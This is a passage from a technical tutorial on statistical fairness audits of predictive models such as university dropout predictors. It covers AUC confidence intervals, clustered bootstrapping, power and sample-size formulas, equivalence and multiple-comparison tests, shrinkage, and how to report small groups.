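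Including the training students causes another problem, because a model usually ranks the cases it was trained on better than new ones. A flexible model may rank them almost perfectly in both groups, which would hide a true gap and shrink the standard error. This optimism is probably small for a logistic regression with seven predictors and 2,541 training students, so the harm here comes mainly from the inflated sample size. *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (2020) examined models judged on their own training data and found that DeLong's interval and a plain bootstrap had clearly worse coverage than intervals corrected for optimism.

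When the test set is separate, an auditor should resample only that set, drawing as many cases each time as the set contains. *Fairness Theatre* resampled its 42,138 test records 5,000 times this way and reported an overall AUC of 0.863, with an interval from 0.859 to 0.867.

DeLong's confidence interval for the AUC describes only the model that was tested. In simulations by Kampf and colleagues with 100 predictors, 800 training cases and 200 test cases, the interval contained the fitted model's AUC 95% of the time, but it contained the AUC that logistic regression could have reached with perfectly estimated coefficients only 68% of the time. A university auditing its own model needs the fitted model's AUC, but a researcher judging the method itself also has to account for uncertainty from the training sample.

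### Several records from the same student

If a dropout model makes a prediction for each student every semester, the test data contain several related records per student. The auditor should then resample whole students, as with shuffling, because resampling individual records makes the interval too narrow.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, measured the difference in simulations based on antibody tests in pigs. They simulated 2,000 data sets per setting, each with 100 animals and six records per animal. They also tried a two-stage version that draws animals and then records within each animal. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals when the true AUC was 0.91 and each animal's status stayed the same throughout. The correlations follow from the variances they set.

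| Correlation between an animal's records | Resampling single records | Resampling whole animals | Resampling animals, then records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.45 | 75% | 94% | 95% |
| 0.98 | 55% | 94% | 95% |

Resampling whole animals worked at every level of correlation. When the records were nearly independent, it widened the intervals very little, while the two-stage version made them wider than necessary. Resampling single records did somewhat better when an animal's status could change between records, but its coverage was still far too low, at 63–65% for the highest correlation.

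Pang and colleagues note that pROC's bootstrap resamples single records, so an auditor with repeated records has to write separate code to resample whole students. Like any bootstrap, this method is less reliable in a small group. The simulations had 60 positive animals and 40 negative ones, but a minority group's 60 dropout records might all come from ten students. The auditor would then be resampling only ten dropouts, and the interval would probably be too narrow even with the right method.

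## How many cases does it take to detect a real gap?

An auditor can estimate before collecting data whether an audit is likely to be informative. The usual aim is 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap. Borchers simulated the power of the shuffling test for ABROCA, using test sets of 100 to 2,000 cases and true AUC gaps from 0.02 to 0.20.

With 1,000 cases split evenly between groups and outcomes, the test reached 80% power only for gaps of 0.10 or more. A gap of 0.05 often needed well over 2,000 cases. When the groups, the outcomes or both had a 90/10 split, power for a gap of 0.10 was still low with 2,000 cases. Borchers notes that test sets in higher education research rarely exceed 2,000 cases, so many findings of "no bias" in that field may come from audits that had little chance of detecting it.

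A z-test on the AUC gap should do somewhat better here because the true curves in these simulations never cross. With normally distributed scores and 2,000 cases, its power to detect a gap of 0.10 would be about 75% if only the groups are uneven, 80% if only the outcomes are uneven, and 35% if both are. Since power depends heavily on the class counts, an auditor who plans to use ABROCA should run Borchers's published code with the counts they expect.

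### A sample-size formula for the AUC gap

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for gaps in error rates and similar measures:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)] / (τ − U)²

In this formula, n is the total number of cases, p₁ is the first group's share of them, τ is the true gap the auditor wants to detect, and U is the largest gap the auditor tolerates, which is zero if any gap counts. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Each σ² is the variance of a group's estimate multiplied by the number of cases in that group.

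Singh and colleagues left the AUC for further work, but Hanley and McNeil's approximate variance supplies the missing σ². For a group with prevalence π and an AUC of A,

σ² = (Q₂ − A²)/π + (Q₁ − A²)/(1 − π)

At an AUC of 0.8, this is 0.196 if half the group has the positive outcome and 0.741 if a tenth does. The table gives the sample sizes for the four kinds of audit compared earlier.

| Group split | Prevalence | Cases for a gap of 0.10 | Positives in the smaller group | Cases for a gap of 0.05 | Positives in the smaller group |
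|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 610 | 154 | 2,460 | 614 |
| 90/10 | 50% | 1,710 | 85 | 6,820 | 341 |
| 50/50 | 10% | 2,330 | 116 | 9,300 | 465 |
| 90/10 | 10% | 6,460 | 65 | 25,840 | 258 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of cases needed. The last audit needs over ten times as many cases as the first but fewer than half as many positives in the smaller group, because its other three classes are so large that they add little error. Even with unlimited data on everyone else, the audit would need 56 minority dropouts to detect a gap of 0.10. A university that has ten minority dropouts in its test data each year would need between six and seven years of data to detect a gap of 0.10, and about 26 years to detect a gap of 0.05.

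### How far to trust these numbers

Singh and colleagues advise treating any such sample size as a rough approximation. The table uses an AUC of 0.8 for both groups, but if the true gap is 0.10, the smaller group's AUC is 0.7 and its estimate is less precise. Allowing for this raises the sample sizes for that gap by about a fifth in the first and last rows, to 730 and 7,860.

The number of cases needed to detect a gap depends on the AUCs being compared as well as the size of the gap. In a balanced audit, it takes about 470 cases to tell an AUC of 0.9 from one of 0.8, but about 920 to tell 0.7 from 0.6. In *powerROC*, Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) make the same point about comparisons between two models.

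The number of cases needed also depends on the assumed distribution of scores. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (Shah, De Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula by Newcombe that gives the AUC the same standard error whichever outcome counts as positive. With that formula, the last audit needs about 4,700 cases instead of 6,460 to detect a gap of 0.10.

A one-sided test also needs about a fifth fewer cases than a two-sided one. Singh and colleagues test only whether the disadvantaged group does worse, so they could use the one-sided cut-off of 1.645, but their formula uses the stricter two-sided cut-off of 1.96.

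An auditor who samples students at random may not get the expected number of dropouts. About half of all samples of 646 minority students would contain fewer than 65. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes "assurance" rules, which set the sample size so that a study meets its target with a chosen probability. The university would need to sample about 750 minority students to have a 90% chance of getting at least 65 dropouts.

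Medical researchers often choose sample sizes for precision instead of power. Grolleau and colleagues recommend a 95% interval for the AUC no wider than 0.1. At an AUC of 0.8, Shah and colleagues calculate that this takes 302 cases at 50% prevalence and 4,252 at 1.8%, of which about 151 and 77 are positive. If both groups in a fairness audit just meet this target, the standard error of the AUC gap between them is 0.036. The power to detect a gap is then about 79% for a gap of 0.10 but only 28% for a gap of 0.05.

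Grolleau and colleagues also mention a common rule of thumb of at least 100 positives and 100 negatives. If each group has exactly that many, an audit has only about a 55% chance of detecting the difference between an AUC of 0.7 in one group and 0.8 in the other.

### Spending a fixed labelling budget

When each case costs the same to label, the auditor can save money by choosing how many cases to take from each group. Singh and colleagues recommend Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling that gives each group a share of the cases proportional to its σ. Two groups with the same AUC and prevalence have the same σ, so each should supply half the cases. If half the majority but only a tenth of the minority drop out, σ is 0.44 for the majority and 0.86 for the minority, and about two thirds of the cases should come from the minority.

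For the AUC, the auditor can also choose how many dropouts and how many stayers to include, because the AUC doesn't depend on prevalence (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022, *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*). Adding dropouts reduces the noise in the estimate without biasing it, if they are a random sample of the group's dropouts. To estimate accuracy or precision from such a sample, the auditor would have to reweight it first.

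All four plans below have 80% power to detect a gap of 0.10 at a university where 10% of students belong to the minority and 10% of each group drops out.

| Sampling plan | Minority dropouts | Minority stayers | Majority dropouts | Majority stayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of students | 65 | 581 | 581 | 5,233 | 6,460 |
| Equal groups | 116 | 1,047 | 116 | 1,047 | 2,326 |
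| Equal classes | 154 | 154 | 154 | 154 | 616 |
| Fewer minority dropouts | 80 | 250 | 410 | 250 | 990 |

A sample with equal class sizes needs the fewest labels but the most minority dropouts. Only 1% of this university's students are minority dropouts, so finding 154 of them would take the records of about 15,400 students. The last plan needs the records of about 8,000 students and still keeps the total number of labels below 1,000.

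Auditors can sample this way only if they know the outcomes before the most laborious step, such as running the model or collecting its inputs. A university has records of who dropped out, but when people have to label each case by hand, the auditor doesn't know which cases are positive until they are labeled. Picking cases with high scores would find more positives but distort the AUC, because those positives would not be typical of all positives.

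Sampling can't help either if the audit already includes every minority dropout. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions. The auditor should calculate the gap within each institution and average the results, because an AUC from the pooled data would also reflect differences between institutions. Borchers also mentions oversampling, which helps only if it brings in new people, because copying existing records adds no information about how the model treats the group.

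Oversampling also puts more of the privacy burden on the minority. With 15,400 students on record, the plan with equal classes would use the data of every minority dropout but only one in nine majority dropouts. Given the privacy concern that Choi and colleagues raise, a university should ask, before collecting sensitive data for the audit, whether the audit could change how it uses the model.

### Counting students, clips and answers

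The formulas assume independent cases, so an auditor first has to establish what counts as one case. *Same Model, Different People* compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative records. One comparison of true positive rates by race used 43 and 31 hospital encounters that ended in readmission in the two groups, but these came from 38 and 24 patients, respectively. Even if all the encounters were independent, the underlying rates would have to differ by about 0.33 for the comparison to have 80% power, assuming rates near one half.

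For a simple average, m records from one person carry about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent records, where ρ is the correlation between that person's records. At a correlation of 0.5, ten records from one student carry less information than two independent records. Students in the same class may also resemble one another. Belitz, Lee and colleagues (2024) address this dependence in *Hierarchical Dependencies in Classroom Settings Influence Algorithmic Bias Metrics*.

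Choi and colleagues criticize two published audits for their small groups, and the unit of analysis matters in both. The first, a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues, found an AUC gap of 0.01 between Hispanic/Latinx and white students. Choi and colleagues stress that the study had only 18 Hispanic/Latinx students, but it had even fewer white students (eight).

The cases in that audit were clips of students' work on maths problems, 38 from the Hispanic/Latinx students and 19 from the white students. About 72% of all clips were positive. If that share held in both groups and the clips were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.13, and the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.36 or more. However, clips from the same student are probably not independent. Even a balanced audit would need about 61,000 cases to detect a true gap of 0.01.

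In the second audit, *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024) tested a model that estimates which skills a student has mastered and predicts whether the next answer will be correct. The data covered 5,856 students in one school district, and the researchers concluded that the model's performance was close to equal across all demographic groups.

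Choi and colleagues point out that only four of these students were Native American. Zambrano and colleagues excluded intersectional groups with fewer than ten students, and their results list no AUC for Native American students. The finding of no bias therefore doesn't apply to them, although the paper's abstract refers to "all the demographic and intersectional groups".

The smallest racial group with a reported AUC was the 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students. Their AUC was 0.786, compared with 0.782 for all students. Students in this data set completed an average of 1,425 problem steps each, so the group's AUC is probably based on about 20,000 answers. If each of the 14 had given only one answer, and half of those answers were correct, the standard error would be about 0.12.

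Zambrano and colleagues report a spread of 0.013 for this AUC, which appears to be the standard deviation across four parts of the data, each with different students. If so, the average of the four has a standard error of about 0.007. That estimate is rough because it comes from four numbers, but the audit measured the model's performance for these 14 students far better than you would expect from so few students. The small group size matters more for whether they represent other Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, especially in other districts.

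### Showing that a gap is small enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the model is fair, so a developer can pass it by testing very few people. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as a regulator tolerates, so a model passes only if the data provide evidence that the gap is smaller.

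The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerated range. With the earlier tolerance of 0.05 and an observed gap of zero, the balanced audit of 1,000 students has a 90% interval from −0.046 to 0.046, so the model just passes. It would fail if the observed gap were larger than 0.004 in either direction, so a model with no true gap would pass only about 11% of the time.

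For a fair model to pass 80% of the time, the university would need about 2,700 balanced cases. With a 90/10 group split and 10% prevalence, it would need about 28,000, including 282 dropouts in the minority group. If the model has a true gap of 0.02, which is well within the tolerance, the balanced audit would need about 5,400 cases.

Even a small group can sometimes have a 95% interval that lies entirely within a tolerance of 0.05. For the group of 14 students in the audit by Zambrano and colleagues, AUC differs from the overall value by 0.004, with a rough 95% interval of −0.017 to 0.025. This result applies to other students only if these 14 are typical.

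An equivalence test can pass a model on almost no evidence if it uses a confidence interval that works poorly for small groups. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) evaluates a system for approving medical treatments in advance, and finds no meaningful disparity if the simple 95% interval for the difference in error rates lies within five percentage points of zero. Suppose the system makes no errors for a group of ten and errs in 3% of 1,000 other cases. The small group's estimated standard error is zero, so the interval for the difference is −4.1 to −1.9 percentage points and the system passes. However, Wilson's interval for the group of ten includes true error rates of up to 28%.

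Proving that a gap is too large is a separate task. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the main concern, and screening for early warnings, where a missed problem is worse. To certify a violation, the paper requires a lower confidence limit for the gap to exceed the tolerance. Its tests use averages over individual cases, so they cover error rates but not the AUC, which averages over pairs. The same reasoning applies to the AUC gap with its usual standard error.

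In the balanced audit with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70, the gap differs significantly from zero, but the one-sided 95% lower limit for its size is just under 0.05. The audit therefore shows that the model ranks cases less accurately in the minority group, but narrowly fails to show that the gap exceeds the 0.05 tolerance.

Some groups are too small to show a statistically significant violation, whatever the model predicts. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how extreme a group's predictions would have to be for a significant result, given the group's size. For example, if a model gives unfavourable predictions to half of all people, the probability that all four members of a group receive one by chance is 1 in 16, or 0.0625. Even this worst possible result wouldn't be significant at the 5% level.

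Verdicts are also more likely to change when the interval contains the tolerance. *Same Model, Different People* compares fairness verdicts when the same models run under different numerical settings, such as lower precision. In one set of comparisons with a tolerance of 0.05, the interval contained the tolerance for 17 verdicts, and 6 of those changed. None of the other 43 verdicts changed.

### Significant gaps from small audits are too large

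A small audit can produce a significant result only if the observed gap is large. In the uneven audit with ten minority dropouts, the standard error is 0.091, so only gaps beyond about 0.18 are significant. If the true gap is 0.05, any significant gap found by such an audit is at least three and a half times the size of the true one.

The table shows the average size of statistically significant gaps in audits of 1,000 students, assuming normally distributed errors and the standard errors for an AUC of 0.8 in both groups.

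| Audit | True gap | Power | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.10 | 95% | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.05 | 43% | 0.08 |
| 90/10 groups, 10% prevalence | 0.10 | 20% | 0.23 |
| 90/10 groups, 10% prevalence | 0.05 | 9% | 0.22 |

In the uneven audit, the significant gaps average nearly the same size whether the true gap is 0.05 or 0.10, so readers can infer little about the true gap from the size of a significant one. When the true gap is 0.05, about 7% of the significant results have the wrong sign. If researchers publish mainly significant gaps, models will look more biased in the published record than they are, especially for the smallest groups.

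Even without a significance filter, the most striking results tend to come from the smallest groups. In the 2022 audit by Zhang and colleagues, the only AUC below 0.5 was 0.46, for five students of two or more races who supplied 12 clips. Zhang and colleagues suggested the small sample might explain it.

An auditor can't discover the problem by calculating power from the observed gap. In the uneven audit, the power calculated from an observed gap of 0.22 would be about 67%, but the actual power to detect a true gap of 0.05 is 9%. The auditor should instead calculate power for the smallest gap that would change what the university does with the model.

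## What can be done with many small groups and no more data?

A university that can't collect more data may still want to audit many groups. Five ethnic categories, two sexes and two modes of study (full-time and part-time) combine into 20 groups, most of them small. Each group's AUC is noisy, and auditors magnify the effect of that noise when they pick the most extreme groups after seeing the results.

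### The largest gap grows with the number of groups

Suppose the university divides 1,000 students evenly into groups, a tenth of each group drops out, and the true AUC is 0.8 in every group. The largest gap is the highest measured AUC minus the lowest. The table uses Hanley and McNeil's standard errors and assumes normally distributed errors.

| Groups | Students per group | SE of each AUC | Average largest gap, in SEs | Average largest gap | Gap that chance exceeds in 5% of audits |
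|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.039 | 1.13 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.061 | 2.33 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.086 | 3.08 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

With ten groups, the best and worst AUCs of a fair model would typically be about 0.93 and 0.67. Splitting the same students into ten groups instead of two makes the average gap between the best and worst AUCs six times as large. Larger standard errors increase the gap by a factor of 2.2, and taking the extremes of ten groups rather than two increases it by a further factor of 2.7.

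When groups differ in size, the highest and lowest AUCs usually come from the smallest groups. If nine groups have a standard error of 0.03 and a tenth has one of 0.09, the tenth has the highest or lowest AUC in about 63% of audits, compared with 20% if all ten were equally precise.

The "AUC Gap" that Lee and colleagues proposed for any number of groups is this same difference between the highest and lowest AUC. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of this kind, including the highest value minus the lowest, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and found that all six summaries overstated the true differences in performance. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model performs less evenly across languages than across age groups only because the data contain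 more languages than age groups.

### Subtracting the noise from the spread

Of the six summaries, the variance is the easiest to correct. On average, the variance of the measured AUCs equals the variance of the true AUCs plus the average squared standard error. Lum and colleagues therefore recommend an estimator that Cochran introduced in 1954:

corrected variance = variance of the measured values − average squared standard error

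Suppose the measured AUCs of the ten groups have a standard deviation of 0.10, or a variance of 0.0100. Subtracting the squared standard error, about 0.0075, leaves an estimated variance of 0.0025 for the true AUCs. Their estimated standard deviation is therefore 0.05, half that of the measured AUCs. The correction needs only the standard errors, so it works for AUCs as well as error rates.

The result is still imprecise with ten groups. Even if all the true AUCs were equal, a corrected standard deviation of 0.06 would not be unusual, so the 0.05 in this example is not evidence that the groups differ. The subtraction can also give a negative variance, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero.

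A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance needs a second correction, because resampling adds about as much noise as the original sampling did. Lum and colleagues derived a "double-corrected" interval for rates, which subtracts nearly twice the squared standard error from each resampled variance. In their tests on 100 simulated groups averaging 50 people each, when the true accuracy was 80% in every group, bootstrap intervals with one correction or none missed the true variance in all 1,000 simulations, while the double-corrected intervals contained it in over 99%. When accuracy did vary between groups, coverage was 10–15% without correction, 60–68% with one correction and 93–95% with two. By the same reasoning, subtracting about twice the squared standard error should also work for the AUC, but their derivation doesn't cover it.

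The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained an income model on census data and compared its true positive rate across racial groups and across age groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data and the smallest age group 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero, which suggested clear differences, but the double-corrected intervals included it.

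### Controlling false alarms across groups

A corrected variance measures how much the groups differ overall, but an auditor usually wants to know which groups the model works badly for. Testing each of ten groups at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten groups, each test uses a level of 0.005 and a cut-off of 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. For a group with ten dropouts, an AUC gap would then have to be about 0.26 instead of 0.18 to be significant, and keeping the same power would take about 70% more data.

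Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use a less strict rule for flagging groups. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The auditor first computes a p-value for each group and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each p-value's rank by the chosen rate and divide by the number of groups.
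3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than this limit.
4. Flag that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

With ten groups and a rate of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.015 and 0.027 and the rest are above 0.20, the procedure flags three groups. The Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would flag only the first.

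Cherian and Candès used their method to search COMPAS for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above the average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and so found a problem that a comparison by race alone would have missed.

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate that a model works well enough to be worse than a false flag, so they control certification more strictly, using bounds that hold for all groups at once. They resample the whole test set many times, scale each group's error by the error expected for its size, and record the largest scaled error each time. A high percentile of these largest errors determines the width of every group's bound. Without the scaling, the bounds would be too wide to be useful except for the largest groups. Groups below a chosen share of the data, 1% in their experiments,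 still get especially wide bounds.

The guarantee holds only for large samples. In simulations with 100 test cases, bounds meant to hold jointly in 90% of audits did so in 82–84%. With 1,600 cases, they did so in 88–91%.

These bounds cover averages over individual cases, such as error rates. Cherian and Candès mention measures over pairs of cases, which would include the AUC, only as a natural extension. But the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs only p-values, so an auditor can use it with the z-test or the shuffling test for AUC gaps. Cherian and Candès's proof for this procedure covers groups that don't overlap, and overlapping groups if the measure is 0 or 1 for each case.

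An auditor can also test the largest AUC gap directly by repeatedly shuffling group labels among cases with the same outcome and recording the highest AUC minus the lowest each time. The shuffled gaps account for both the number of groups and their sizes. A significant result shows that the model's scores differ between some groups, but it doesn't identify which ones.

### Adapting the test to each group's size

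Corrections for multiple testing rely on accurate p-values, which the usual formulas don't provide for tiny groups. To compare favourable predictions, the size-adaptive test by Ferrara and colleagues counts the favourable and unfavourable predictions inside and outside the group. It uses a normal approximation if all four counts are at least 30, and a Bayesian model otherwise.

The Bayesian model starts from a prior, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data. Under the default prior, all possible shares for the four counts are equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary case to each count. A computer then draws many sets of shares that fit the data and the prior, calculates the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. If a model finds all ten of a group's dropouts, the Bayesian interval for the true positive rate is almost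 the same as the Wilson interval.

The exact switching point matters little. In an income data set, switching at 20 or 30 cases made almost no difference to how many violations the test found, while switching at a single case produced about 6% more.

The prior matters much more in the smallest groups. For the two girls under 18 in the same data set, the interval for the gap in favourable predictions ran up to 0.488 with the default prior. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on the training data instead, the upper limit fell to between 0.000 and 0.037, depending on how they weighted that prior. Such a prior assumes that the training data are a good guide to the group's results, and two girls are too few to test that assumption.

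Ferrara and colleagues' test works for measures computed from a confusion matrix, such as error rates, but not for the AUC. They also test each group separately, so an auditor with many groups still has to correct for multiple comparisons.

No test can make up for a lack of positives. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model gives unfavourable predictions to 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, before their test can show that the group is at a disadvantage. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on their test, used a simulation to measure how often a significance test detects a real gap. The simulated model found 85% of positives in a large reference group and 70% in each small group, a gap of −0.15.

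| Approximate positives in the small group | Share of groups with a significant gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

With five positives, the test hardly distinguishes a real gap from none, since in a related experiment it also found significant gaps in about 7% of groups that had none. In a dropout audit where 10% of students are positives, the small group would need about 1,200 students to include 120 positives. These tests used the model's predictions for its training cases and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Such a correction would have lowered the detection rates.

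The study also proposes replacing the largest gap with an average over all groups. Each group contributes the distance from zero to the nearer end of its gap's interval, or nothing if the interval includes zero. For example, a gap with an interval from −0.30 to −0.05 contributes 0.05. This average is mostly unaffected by noise, but it also leaves out real gaps in groups too small to show them, so splitting the data more finely can make the result look better.

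Ignoring gaps that may be noise helps when developers retrain a model to reduce its gaps. In the same study's simulations, a penalty on every observed gap lowered the average gap in the smallest groups by 0.090 in the training data but by only 0.037 in new data, because much of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise. A penalty that concentrated on statistically supported gaps lowered the average by 0.098 in the training data and 0.071 in new data, and harmed the model's predictions about as much.

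### Borrowing information from other groups

Tests can only report that a small group's AUC is uncertain. To estimate it more precisely without new data, an auditor has to assume that other groups are informative about it. Shrinkage does this by moving each group's AUC towards the average of all groups:

shrunken AUC = average + w × (measured AUC − average)

w = V / (V + SE²)

Here V is the variance of the true AUCs between groups, and the corrected variance is an estimate of it. In the earlier example, V is 0.0025 and the squared standard error is 0.0075, so w is 0.25. If the average AUC is 0.80 and one group measures 0.65, its shrunken AUC is 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.76. A group with the same measured AUC but 100 dropouts and 900 stayers has a standard error of only 0.027. This smaller error gives the group's own data more weight, so w is 0.77 and the shrunken AUC is 0.68.

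If V is right, shrinkage halves the typical error for the groups with ten dropouts, from 0.086 to 0.043. This is an average over groups, and estimates for unusual groups have larger errors. If a group's true AUC is 0.60, its shrunken AUC averages 0.75, so three quarters of its difference from the average disappears. In this example, shrinkage makes the estimate less accurate for any group whose true AUC is more than about 0.11 from the average. An auditor looking for the worst-served group can therefore miss it by shrinking the estimates.

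Shrunken AUCs are also too close together to measure the largest gap between groups. With a V of 0.0025 and ten groups, the gap between the highest and lowest AUCs would average about 0.15 for the true AUCs, 0.31 for the measured ones, and 0.08 for the shrunken ones.

The auditor also has to estimate V from the same noisy groups. With ten groups and a true V of 0.0025, the corrected variance would be zero or negative in about a third of audits. Shrinkage would then give every group the same AUC, reducing all the gaps to zero. A cautious auditor would try several plausible values of V and publish the unshrunken AUCs alongside the shrunken ones.

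Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, borrow information about the scores across groups. They fit a second model, the evaluation model, which describes how the first model's scores are distributed for positives and negatives in each group. They then simulate many scores from it and use these to calculate the AUC, false positive rate or precision.

In a simple version, scores follow normal curves whose averages depend on age and ethnicity. If a group has only two dropouts, the evaluation model can estimate the spread of dropouts' scores from other groups, and their average partly from groups of the same age or ethnicity. Miller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated heart-disease model and on real predictions of hospital readmission, comparing estimates from small samples with values from much larger data sets. In both tests, their method was consistently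 more accurate for small groups than using each group's data alone.

The main assumption is that the evaluation model has the right form. If a small group has one kind of dropout that the model being evaluated detects and another that it misses, a single normal curve based on other groups would hide the difference between them. Miller and colleagues check how well the evaluation model predicts scores it wasn't fitted to, and recommend using only the group's own data if it does worse than a simple curve fitted to each group separately. This check is sensible, but it can't show much about the shape of a distribution when a group has only ten dropouts.

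Regression can also borrow information across groups that share attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports considerably more accurate estimates than calculating each group's metric separately, especially for small groups, on two public data sets and several partly simulated ones. In a simple additive version, if the AUC is 0.02 lower for women and 0.03 lower for part-time students, the regression predicts that it is 0.05 lower for part-time women. This prediction can miss a problem that affects only part-time women, perhaps because the data omit childcare duties, if there are too few of them to change the estimate. The paper uses goodness-of-fit tests to identify which factors drive the differences, but these tests also have little power when the unusual group is tiny.

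### Using students whose outcomes are unknown

A university usually has scores for current students long before it knows who will drop out. Semi-supervised methods combine these unlabelled cases with the labelled ones. According to *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), Gao and Gronsbell developed such a method for the fairness metrics of a fixed classifier. It fills in the missing outcomes with estimated probabilities, calibrated to agree with the known outcomes.

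The same idea can give an AUC if each unlabelled student counts partly as a dropout and partly as a stayer, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. Calibrating these probabilities is essential. Suppose the model gives half the minority students a risk of 2% and the other half a risk of 18%, but 10% of each half actually drop out. The true AUC is 0.5. If the auditor filled in the outcomes with the model's own probabilities, the AUC would be 0.72, however many students there were, because the calculation assumes those probabilities are correct.

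Calibrating with the minority's own outcomes removes this error but again relies on too few labelled students. With 100 labelled students, each half contains about five dropouts, so its estimated dropout rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. The standard error of the minority's AUC is 0.083 using the labelled students alone, and in this example adding unlimited unlabelled students would not reduce it.

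The unlabelled data show precisely how many students have each score, but the main uncertainty is how scores relate to outcomes. Large gains in precision therefore require a further assumption, for example that risk rises with the score in the same way in every group. If that relationship differs in one small group, the assumption could hide the problem the audit was meant to find.

### Merging groups

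An auditor who merges small groups assumes that the model works about equally well for all of them. The auditor should again calculate the AUC within each group and average the results.

Averaging the AUC over ten groups with ten dropouts each lowers the standard error from 0.086 to 0.027. If the true AUC were 0.70 in all ten groups and 0.80 in a majority of 90 dropouts and 810 stayers, the average gap would be about 2.4 times its standard error. The gap for a single small group would be only about equal to its standard error.

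Averaging can also hide a gap. If nine of the ten groups had a true AUC of 0.80 and the tenth had 0.60, the average would be 0.78. The gap of 0.02 would be smaller than its standard error. Even in a much larger audit, the average would look like a small problem for all ten groups rather than a severe problem for one.

The same calculation applies to merging data from several universities. If the true gap differs between universities, the average may not describe any of them. The corrected variance can show whether the gaps vary more than chance would explain, though only imprecisely when there are few universities.

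If an auditor weights the groups or universities by their estimated precision, a group that the model happens to rank perfectly will receive all the weight, because its estimated standard error is zero. The auditor can avoid this by calculating every weight from the class counts and one common AUC.

### Leaving groups out or reporting them as unresolved

Many audits exclude groups below a minimum size. This avoids publishing very noisy estimates and reduces the largest gap expected by chance, but it assumes that the excluded groups would not have changed the conclusion. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups could further marginalise people who are already marginalised. An audit that excludes these groups can support conclusions only about the remaining ones.

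Excluding small groups from an audit can also give a developer a reason to collect less data, because the excluded groups can't count against the model. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) uses hypothesis tests to build metrics that encourage collecting more data instead. The equivalence tests described earlier can have a similar effect.

An auditor can instead keep every group in the results and mark some as unresolved. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends doing this for groups without a significant gap and reporting the measured gap, its interval, the group's counts, and either the power or the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect. The table applies this to three groups, using a tolerance of 0.05. The comparison group has an AUC of 0.80 and is so large that its error is negligible.

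| Dropouts / stayers | Measured gap | 95% interval | Gap detectable with 80% power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 9,000 | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.02 | Within the tolerance |
| 100 / 900 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 0.08 | Gap found |
| 10 / 90 | −0.10 | −0.29 to 0.09 | 0.24 | Unresolved |

The second and third groups have the same measured gap, but only the second has enough dropouts to show that the gap isn't due to chance. Excluding small groups would remove the third row, and reporting only significant gaps would make that row look like the first.

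Publishing exact counts for very small groups can reveal who is in them, so the university may have to give ranges instead. It also has to decide how to use the model for a group whose result is unresolved. For example, staff could review those students' cases without relying on the score, which would limit the harm if the model ranks them badly.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also recommends a different kind of evidence when an auditor suspects harm in a group too small to test. The auditor can examine which features the model uses, how the decision procedure works, and how group membership could affect the outcome. If the dropout model relies on library visits and most members of a small group live far from campus, the university has a reason to doubt their scores even if only two of them have dropped out.
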